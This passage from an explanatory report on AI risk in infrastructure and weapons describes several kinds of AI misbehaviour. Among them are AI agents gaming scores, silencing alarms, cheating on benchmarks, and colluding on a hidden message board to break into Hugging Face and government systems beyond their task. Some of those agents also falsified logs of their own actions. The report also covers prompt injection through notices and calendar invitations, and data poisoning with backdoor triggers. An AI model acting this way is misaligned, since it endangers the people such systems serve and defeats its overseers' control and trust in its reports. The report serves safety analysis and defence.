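The attack therefore caused some of the intended harm in two-thirds of the runs. In ten of those runs, the robot also finished its chore. These are the most worrying for a plant owner, because a supervisor who checked only whether the job was done would have seen nothing wrong.

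Complicated harm was harder to cause. Across the same three styles of wording, when the harmful instruction came from a notice, robots completed an average of 63% of the steps for breaking objects but only 15% of the steps with the knife. When the harmful instruction was part of the task instruction, they completed about 57% and 45%. The task instruction also reached the part of the system that makes plans, which helped the robot carry out several steps in order. Once the model chose a harmful action, the rest of the system almost always carried it out.

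Instructions also spread between robots. When only the first of two robots "saw" the notice, the second took part in the sabotage in all five runs. When only the second saw it, the first never took part. The model received both robots' observations in one text and chose their actions in order, so the notice could affect only the actions that came after it. In a repeat of the first test, the second robot took part in three of five runs, so these figures are rough.

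Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped the spread in all five runs. But the robots still shared a memory, and a message tailored to the second robot's chore got through that memory in one of five attempts. A utility that has one agent read the notes for many substations should expect a similar problem, because a false note about one site could influence what the agent does at another.

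The study included 252 runs, but most conditions had only five. The model is old and small, and the system had no filters against injected text. A current model with good filters would surely resist more of these attacks.

### The calendar invitation

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an earlier demonstration with real products and household equipment. The researchers used their own accounts to attack assistants built on Google's Gemini models. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. When the victim later asks the assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant reads the title, and the instruction can make it use its other tools.

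In this way they opened an apartment's windows and turned on its boiler. They demonstrated 14 attacks in all, including some that deleted calendar entries, sent out the victim's emails or started a video call. The attacker needed an email address and a laptop, but no special knowledge of machine learning or access to Google's computers.

They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, and judged that Google's countermeasures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Google added requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and software that looks for injected instructions. Google's reply, which the paper includes, calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had used them to open a window.

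### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

David C of the NCSC wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, unlike database injection, may never be fully preventable. He considers a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that outsiders can always trick into using its authority for them. He warns buyers against any product that claims to stop the problem, and notes that filters for known phrases fail because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

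Google is more optimistic but doesn't claim to have solved the problem either. In its reply to Nassi and colleagues, it describes several layers of defence and promises to keep improving them. Google researchers also worked with ETH Zurich on an early design meant to limit the damage through the structure of the whole system, rather than relying on the model to spot every attack.

The NCSC gives similar advice. Designers should assume that an attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow, and should limit those tools with software that contains no language model. A simple rule is to give an agent no more authority than the person whose text it is reading. An agent that reads contractors' work orders could then do only what a contractor may do, which does not include opening breakers. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C suggests that the job may not suit a language model.

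Such a rule removes some of the convenience that makes an agent attractive. If a person has to approve every action that follows from an outsider's text, control room staff take back much of the work.

### Poisoned data and tampered models

An attacker may also tamper with the controller before it starts work. *Poisoning* means adding false or misleading examples to a model's training data. It can create a backdoor, a hidden response that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors in robots and similar machines that behave normally until triggered by a certain input or something in their surroundings. An attacker with access to the finished model can instead alter or replace the model file.

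For this route, the attacker needs access to the training data, the supplier or the place where the owner stores the model. The town's pump scheduler might retrain every month on past readings. Someone who can edit those readings could add examples in which running the pump appears to be the best choice whenever three sensors show a certain combination of values. Ordinary testing would probably miss that combination, as it misses other rare inputs. To trigger the behavior, the attacker would only have to make the three sensors show those values.

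Attackers have long tampered with suppliers' software too, but an investigator can read ordinary code and may find the line that does the damage. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, and a poisoned one may contain no number that looks suspicious on its own. An owner can detect a swapped model file by comparing its digital fingerprint with the supplier's, but the fingerprints will still match if the poisoning happened before the supplier created the file. Restoring a backup likewise helps only if the backup is older than the tampering.

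The defence that Chung and Zhang tested shows how strongly training data can shape a controller's behaviour. They added falsified readings during training, and the resulting controller behaved completely differently under attack. They did this to make the controller safer, not to hide a trigger in it, so their result is only indirect evidence that an attacker could take over a controller by poisoning its training data. Attackers have not used poisoning in any of the infrastructure incidents described so far, and they have little reason to try it while default passwords still work.

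### How much do simulations and smart homes prove?

None of these experiments took over an AI that runs a real power grid. The learned voltage controller and the kitchen robots existed only in simulation, and the Gemini attacks, which were delivered through calendar invitations, affected one apartment. Real plants have protection systems and trained staff, and their equipment doesn't respond to calendar invitations.

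Xie finds in *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems* that research on AI in power systems still relies heavily on offline tests and a limited range of simulated conditions. This weakens the evidence for the defences as much as for the attacks. A controller that had no violations under two simulated attacks may do worse under a third, or when a sensor fails while a line is out for repair.

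The evidence is stronger for some routes than for others. Criminals and governments have broken into industrial computers many times, and Stuxnet used false readings to help destroy machines. Putting AI in the controller makes neither attack harder. These two attacks are also the main dangers for numerical systems such as Swissgrid's Optimizer and the controller at the Japanese chemical plant.

The objection is stronger for prompt injection at present. The apartment experiment shows that injected text can move physical equipment through a commercial product, and that equipment could as easily be a breaker as a window. But most language-model agents at utilities only give advice, and an attack can open a breaker directly only if the agent has permission to operate it. Utilities may be tempted to give that permission to save staff time, as Swissgrid and Google were with their numerical systems.

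## Can an AI system exploit flaws in its own environment?

An AI controller can exploit a flaw without any attacker. Developers often train controllers by scoring what they do, and training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score. If exploiting a mistake in the simulator, a sensor or the scoring program earns more points than doing the job, the controller may learn to exploit the mistake.

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for the dirt it picks up. If it earns one point per gram and the room holds 100 grams of dirt, cleaning the room once earns 100 points. The robot can earn another 100 each time it dumps the dirt back on the floor and picks it up again. AI researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. The robot satisfies the literal measure of success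 in a way its designers did not want.

Russell and Norvig suggest rewarding a clean floor instead. The robot then gains nothing by dumping dirt, but it still needs a sensor to tell whether the floor is clean. If its camera can't see under the sofa, pushing dirt there earns as many points as removing it.

Such tricks may be rare among the actions a system could take, but training searches for actions that work, much as an attacker searches for a rare input, and it may try millions of them in a simulator. Suppose the simulator for the town's water pump mistakenly omits the electricity charge when the motor runs for less than a minute. A controller that happens to try a short burst gets free water, and after enough training it may run the pump only in short bursts. In the real town, those bursts would cost money and wear out the motor.

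Real systems have behaved this way for at least a decade. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

### When silencing an alarm beats fixing the fault

Suppose the owner of a chemical plant wants fewer faults. Faults are hard to count, so the owner counts alarms instead. The plant's AI controller loses one point for each alarm on the operators' screen and one for each hour of lost production.

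A pump has a worn bearing that sets off ten alarms a day. Without a repair, the bearing has a 20% chance of failing within the month, which would stop production for 100 hours. Repairing it would stop production for 40 hours. The controller can also raise the temperature limit that triggers the alarm, which stops the alarms without fixing the bearing.

| Action | Alarms in a month | Expected hours of lost production | Expected score |
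|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 300 | 20 | −320 |
| Repair the bearing | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Raise the alarm limit | 0 | 20 | −20 |

Silencing the alarm scores 20 points higher than making the repair. The owner would still prefer the repair, because a failed bearing could also start a fire, and the score leaves out most of the harm from a failure. If a failure does as much harm as losing 1,000 hours of production, silencing the alarm has an expected loss of 200 hours, five times the loss from the repair.

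More generally, silencing scores better than repairing when

*bL* + *dF* < *C*

Here *b* is the chance of a breakdown while the score is still running, *L* is the number of points lost in a breakdown, *d* is the chance that staff notice the changed limit, *F* is the fine if they do, and *C* is the number of points lost by making the repair. In the table, *F* is zero. With a fine of 500 points, repairing earns more on average if staff notice more than 4% of the time. The controller doesn't have to calculate any of this, because training will have made silencing more common if it earned more points on average.

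A penalty discourages silencing that staff notice, so training may favour silencing that they miss. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, says that developers may inadvertently train models to evade their monitors, and that this was mainly a theoretical concern until recently.

Denying the controller any permission to change alarm limits is safer. Even then, a controller that runs the plant's fans might learn to cool the temperature sensor instead of the bearing.

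### Accidents, cheating and break-ins

People say "the AI exploited a bug" about very different events. Sometimes a system encounters a flaw by accident, as the town's pump controller did when its sensor cable corroded. The controller did not search for the flaw or gain anything from it, so the failure happens only when a cable corrodes. A programmer can fix it by making the software reject blank readings.

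A controller that silences alarms to raise its score is more dangerous, because it will silence them whenever a bearing wears out. Its record also looks better as the plant's condition declines. But it stays within the permissions its owner gave it, so the owner can at least work out the most harm it could do.

An AI system can also use a flaw to gain access its owner never gave it. Suppose the agent that schedules the town's pump cannot reach the price data it needs. It finds a password in an old maintenance note and uses it to get the data from another server. That server also controls the chlorine equipment. Even if the agent never uses that equipment, the greatest harm it could do, *H* in the inequality for expected harm, is now much larger than its owner thinks.

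An AI system can exploit a security flaw to cheat on a task. OpenAI describes an agent assigned to recreate a software package. The agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in the testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward. Its written reasoning included a question about whether this was allowed, then moved on. OpenAI found that this kind of elaborate cheating became more common during one training run and that the training then reinforced it.

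### How often do models cheat?

Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, models had to find hidden strings by a set route and under clear rules. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports.

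In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published rates for a wider range of models. Its benchmark has 25 scenarios and records how often an agent uses a loophole to score well without really doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these results:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
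| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Judging by the best results, developers can greatly reduce cheating. But Gray Swan says in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. If an agent had 100 independent chances a day and took 0.8% of them, the probability of at least one cheat that day would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, it would be about 98%.

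A well-designed control room should offer far fewer chances to cheat than a benchmark built to provide them. Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. That was still the lowest rate on CheatBench, according to IT Brew. The next-lowest was 39%, and Grok's was 78%. Mazeika said that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help.

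Both benchmarks show that a model can score well on a task without doing it, and that an owner's choice of model makes a large difference. Neither measures how often a controller would tamper with a plant.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent is told about a vulnerability in a program and must use it to retrieve a hidden string called a flag.

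OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises. Many exercises have no proper solution, because the named vulnerability doesn't allow a break-in. The benchmark's developers put the share of such exercises at 30 to 40%, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

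OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July, an agent that had been given an impossible exercise found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them, and asked for help. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

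Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without solving it. They could have submitted the flags and received a perfect score. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag. The agents spent the following days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version did not have.

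METR judged that the agents turned to Hugging Face more to learn how the scoring worked than to steal the answers. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and the next day agents began running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, but it did not improve their scores.

An impossible exercise is like a bearing that nobody can repair in the alarm example. Honest work earns the controller nothing, so a penalty for cheating leaves it with no rewarded alternative. OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board were among the 198 that its models had never solved. It is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely, which gives them a better option than cheating.

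The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system, and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

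OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until after it had ended. The attack shrank early on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons that METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised its first alert about the agents' activity on 19 July, eight days after they had begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Staff connected the alert to the break-in the next day.

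OpenAI says one of its teams had already seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. The company also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

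Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it had received permission. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent rather than an outsider. A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical."

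METR's evidence has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. Agents had also falsified some records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were only small, obvious tests. Investigators of an accident at a plant could have the same problem if they relied on the AI controller's own log.

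### Rogue AI or negligence?

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, rejects the idea that the agents went rogue. He told Gulf News that they "did exactly what they were trained to do". He said that their isolation was extremely lax and that they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the break-in negligence. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), he dismisses AI doomsday arguments in general as "sci-fi" and says they help the companies recruit.

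OpenAI's account supports much of this. The company thinks the unauthorised communication arose because it had trained models to work in teams on some tasks. It also ran the tests without the protections that its customers' models have. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

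The criticism that OpenAI's isolation was lax is only partly fair. OpenAI had tested it, and the agents got past it through previously unknown flaws that no available patch would have fixed. The slow response is harder to excuse than the failed isolation.

Misra's explanation also gives cause for concern. Nobody at OpenAI meant to reward attacks on Hugging Face. If training on teamwork and puzzles can produce such attacks as a side effect, training a plant controller on alarms and energy use could also produce unintended behaviour.

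Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group of agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over "the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He called for the industry to slow down.

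Amodei also wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) supports this, reporting that three Anthropic models broke into three other organisations during tests.

In another case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on healthcare, not taking a hacking test, when it met blocks on an Australian government website. According to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, it broke into the Medicare statistics service and gained access to three other government systems. The service held only aggregate statistics, and separate systems held individual claims. But the case weakens the argument that agents break in only when asked to hack something. The Australian government complained that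 OpenAI took almost three months to tell it.

The forecast by Anthropic's CEO about the internet is much weaker. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, pointed out that ordinary malware can run on a hijacked device at almost no cost, whereas AI agents need models and a lot of computing power. A company can cut off agents that use its models, and agents that run on open models still need someone to pay for the computers.

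Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks that agents might get around this by finding ways to run on a cloud provider's computers, where their developer could not switch them off. According to Gulf News, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replies that few places in the world could host the best models, because they need huge data centres. Amodei's period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

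Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 showed how far a failure at one provider can spread.

### From a hacking test to a power plant

A plant owner can decide what to let an AI do without settling this dispute. If the main cause was negligence, the owner should ask whether a water utility with a few IT staff would be more careful than OpenAI. If it was the models' own tendencies, better security at OpenAI will not protect a plant that runs another company's model. In POWER, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy advised infrastructure operators to treat the incidents as near-misses. He considered them side effects of attempts to reach some other goal, and stressed that AI can exploit a flaw within minutes, while operators may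 take months to discover an attack and recover.

An AI controller also faces fewer obstacles to causing harm. The OpenAI agents had to get onto the internet, find credentials and break into servers before they could do any damage. An AI controller already has an account that can operate the plant's equipment, so it may only need to send a permitted command to silence an alarm or push a machine past its normal limits.

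However, several features of the July tests would be unusual in a plant. The models were very good at hacking, they were instructed to hack, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Tens of thousands of agents ran at once, some for days, whereas a utility might run one agent or a dozen. METR thinks the agents achieved things together that even long-running agents could not have achieved alone.

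The AI systems that now control physical equipment are also much simpler than language-model agents. Neither Swissgrid's Optimizer nor the controller at the Japanese chemical plant has any reported ability to write programs or log in to other computers. Numerical controllers like these could still game a flawed score with the actions they have, as in the alarm example, but they could not carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. That danger comes from language-model agents, which at present mostly just advise.

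A controller may also stop learning once its owner installs it. It then can't discover new tricks by trial and error, but it keeps any habits it learned in training. Habits that depend on a flaw in the simulator will probably just make it perform badly in the plant, while those that depend on a real sensor's blind spot or a real alarm setting will keep working.

AI systems that run infrastructure are also likely to be given impossible tasks. A building's owner might require a controller to cut energy use by 30% while keeping every room below 24 degrees. On most days it can do both, but in a heatwave it may be able to meet the targets only by making a thermometer read low. This conflict can arise unintentionally, just as ExploitGym's developers did not intend to include unsolvable exercises.

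It is still unknown whether the OpenAI agents would have stopped short of physical harm. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done worse under other conditions. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former OpenAI safety worker complains about this limit and asks whether the agents would have taken down a hospital's computers. A few agents did refuse, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack.

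A plant is also more dangerous because there is less time to respond. OpenAI could take eight days to notice the attack because the damage was mostly to data and passwords, but FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour in 2003. Since the incident, OpenAI has told staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is a large improvement, but under the same rule Knight Capital's router could have traded for 30 of its 45 minutes before anyone paused it.

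Stopping is also easier in a test, where an agent loses only a point on a benchmark if it reports that a hacking exercise is impossible and stops. If a grid controller stops during a heatwave because it cannot meet all its targets, the operators need another controller or enough practice to keep the grid running by hand.

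## What is different about AI-controlled weapons?

A power station should run without damaging anything, so a simple check can reject any command that would overheat a boiler. A weapon is meant to cause damage, so a check on it has to tell the right target from the wrong one, which is much harder than comparing a temperature with a limit.

Mistakes are also harder to contain. Nobody can undo a missile strike, and switching a weapon off isn't always safe. A town can manage without a water pump for an hour, but an air-defence battery that shuts down during an attack leaves the people it protects exposed.

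Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas armed forces fight opponents who look for weaknesses. Those opponents can exploit predictable behaviour even when the code has no mistakes. For example, if a missile battery fires at anything that dives toward it, an enemy can send cheap diving decoys until the battery runs out of missiles.

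### One fault in every copy

Paul Scharre helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems before joining the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He sorts weapons by what a person can still do once the weapon is active. A human "in the loop" corresponds roughly to advisory use, and a human "on the loop" to supervised use. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can step in while the weapon operates.

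Scharre compares several weapons that attack enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that its crew has chosen. The Harpy, a small flying bomb, can circle for more than two and a half hours and dive into any radar it finds, and its operators may be unable to recall it. An autonomous drone with several missiles could strike repeatedly. If all three used the same faulty targeting software, the HARM would have little chance to find a wrong target, the Harpy could hit one wrong target, and the drone could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

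For a fleet of identical drones, a rough upper limit is

wrong attacks ≤ *n* × min(*m*, *r* × *t*)

where *n* is the number of drones, *m* is the number of missiles on each, *r* is how many each can fire per hour, and *t* is the number of hours before someone stops them. Take 50 drones with four missiles each, firing at most one every ten minutes. If commanders stop the fleet after 20 minutes, it can make up to 100 wrong attacks. If they can't reach it, the limit is 200.

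Scharre's argument centres on the multiplication by *n*. People make mistakes in war all the time, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Copies of a program can, like the 100 power plants with one shared flaw. Scharre cites eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Those aircraft had pilots and the fault did not fire any weapons, but a similar fault in targeting software could have been much worse.

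Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one that people control. His argument is about how much damage a failure could do. It depends on human errors being largely independent, and the best-documented case casts some doubt on that.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies objects on radar and guides missiles to intercept them. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

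A British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which named eight contributory factors. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had. The Tornado's identification transponder, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had a fault its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery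 crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry also criticised their training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

American investigators attributed the shootdown more to the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command said the transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado. Both investigations found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence.

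Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could look again before anything fired. But on 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the precaution failed. By his account, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at the command centre, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

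Central Command gave a different account. It found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and that the centre ordered the launch, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and sensors | Classified an aircraft as a missile because the criteria were too broad | Showed a false missile track, according to Hawley |
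| Operators | Accepted the classification and fired within the rules | Made the launchers ready without realising they would fire (Hawley), or ordered the launch (Central Command) |
| Equipment and preparation | Faulty transponder, missing codes, poor communications and training | Training that encouraged trust in the system |

In the Tornado case, the software apparently did what its programmers intended, so the problem was one of validity, meaning that they had specified the wrong thing. The operators' share of the responsibility is harder to judge because the Army had prepared them badly to catch the computer's errors. According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

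The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. When real targets are rare, even a weapon with a very low error rate can be wrong in a large share of its attacks. Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, but it engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so the aircraft made up 18% of its 11 engagements. If Patriot had engaged 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of its engagements.

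These cases weaken the assumption that human errors are independent. Central Command found that the operators who tracked the F/A-18 grew more confident because their reports agreed. But the operators had similar training and equipment, and each heard what the others had concluded.

The cases also support Scharre's main point. He notes that the operators regained control quickly and that neither incident led to a string of further shootings. Shutting Patriot down for the whole war would also have put allied forces at risk. The Defense Science Board judged that it had intercepted eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them caused damage or deaths among allied forces.

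### Can an enemy break into the weapons themselves?

No enemy caused the Patriot shootings, but American weapons have had many flaws that an enemy could exploit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed security tests done from 2012 to 2017 on weapons under development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that testers routinely found vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten a weapon's mission. They took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications.

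Officials in charge of the weapons still believed the systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every weapon or imitated every kind of attacker. According to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018), the auditors warned that "an entire generation of systems" had probably been designed without enough attention to cybersecurity.

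The findings are old, and GAO cautioned that developers may fix a flaw before a weapon enters service. It also withheld the weapons' names for security reasons, so outsiders can't check which ones improved. Although the tests were not about AI, an AI controller would run on the same kinds of computers and networks. Finding flaws in such systems has also become much easier since 2018.

The Pentagon is now adding AI to such systems. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty's summary of a later GAO report, describes ten American projects. One would help the crew of a new infantry fighting vehicle spot enemy drones. Another would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together autonomously. A flaw in that shared software could affect drones that otherwise have little in common.

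### The radio link as a weakness and an off switch

Having a person approve strikes does not fix any of these flaws. In a 2023 interview with TIME, Max Tegmark said that military guardrails meant to stop AI from deciding who lives and dies "do nothing to address cyber vulnerabilities", and that nominal human involvement does not guarantee meaningful control. An intruder who can falsify the target's position on a screen can mislead the person who approves the strike, just as false sensor readings can mislead a grid operator.

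Human approval does not change the number of flaws, *N*, as Tegmark says, but it can lower *q*, the chance that safeguards fail, if the person sees something that the attacker or the faulty program has not affected. Scharre gives an example from the 1999 Kosovo war. An American crew was steering a guided weapon toward coordinates where headquarters expected a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the image from the weapon's camera sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

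That rescue depended on a radio link, which is also a weakness. An enemy can jam a link with noise, or perhaps hijack a poorly protected one by sending false commands. A former Pentagon official, writing in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), argues that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. A drone that finds its own target can finish its mission without a link.

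If the drone's designers remove the link altogether, however, nobody can call off an attack on a church. The enemy can also still try to fool the drone's sensors or tamper with its software before launch. Removing the link may be reasonable for a weapon that searches a small area of sea for a few minutes and can hit only one ship, but it looks much worse for a drone that carries several missiles and can roam for a day.

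Scharre describes a compromise in which a drone searches for targets by itself, then sends a picture of the target to a person for approval. This needs far less radio capacity than flying the drone remotely. The drone's designers still have to decide what it should do if no answer comes. If it attacks anyway, an enemy can remove the human check by jamming the link. If it holds fire, jamming protects the target.

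### When two automated forces react to each other

Two automated forces could start a battle that neither government wants, even if both programs work as designed. Suppose each side's drones answer every incoming shot with two of their own, and a sensor error makes one drone fire once. The replies grow from 2 shots to 4 to 8, and the tenth is 1,024 shots. If each reply takes 30 seconds, the tenth comes after five minutes. If officers take half an hour over each reply, it comes after five hours, which leaves time to telephone the other side or change the rule.

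The danger in this example comes from combining a rule that escalates with reactions too fast for anyone to correct it. The rule, not the speed, makes the exchange grow. If each side fired one shot for every two it received, the exchange would soon die out at any speed. Real forces would also run short of ammunition or targets. Neither side can test in advance how the two programs will interact, because neither knows the other's program.

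Scharre's closest real example is the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. American regulators first blamed an automated program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally take hours to sell, and said high-speed trading programs had reacted to it. Later investigators disputed parts of this account, and prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation. Exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre points out that war has no referee who can halt both sides.

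Even one autonomous drone could make a crisis worse. A government might send it to patrol a tense border because no pilot would be at risk. If the drone can attack anything that meets its program's criteria, the government has in effect let the program decide whether to start fighting.

### Nuclear command

Nuclear weapons need separate treatment because leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to use them, and a single mistake could kill millions of people. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm.

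Nobody knows whether Petrov's superiors would have launched missiles if he had reported an attack. But his case shows that a person in the loop can help by having an independent reason to doubt the computer. The Patriot crew in Kuwait were also in the loop, but they had no such reason. They had a minute to decide, their communications were poor, and they had been trained to trust the system.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty with inspections. It covered only that decision, so either country could honour it even if faulty software gave its leaders a false warning. Security experts from both countries have called for guardrails on military AI, including in nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone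 capabilities* (2026).

Autonomous weapons could raise the nuclear danger even if they don't control any nuclear missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* warns that small, stealthy drones or swarms are hard to detect and could make surprise attacks easier. A government that fears losing its nuclear forces or command centres to such an attack has a reason to act sooner, which leaves less time to check whether a warning is real.

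### Deployment and rules in late 2026

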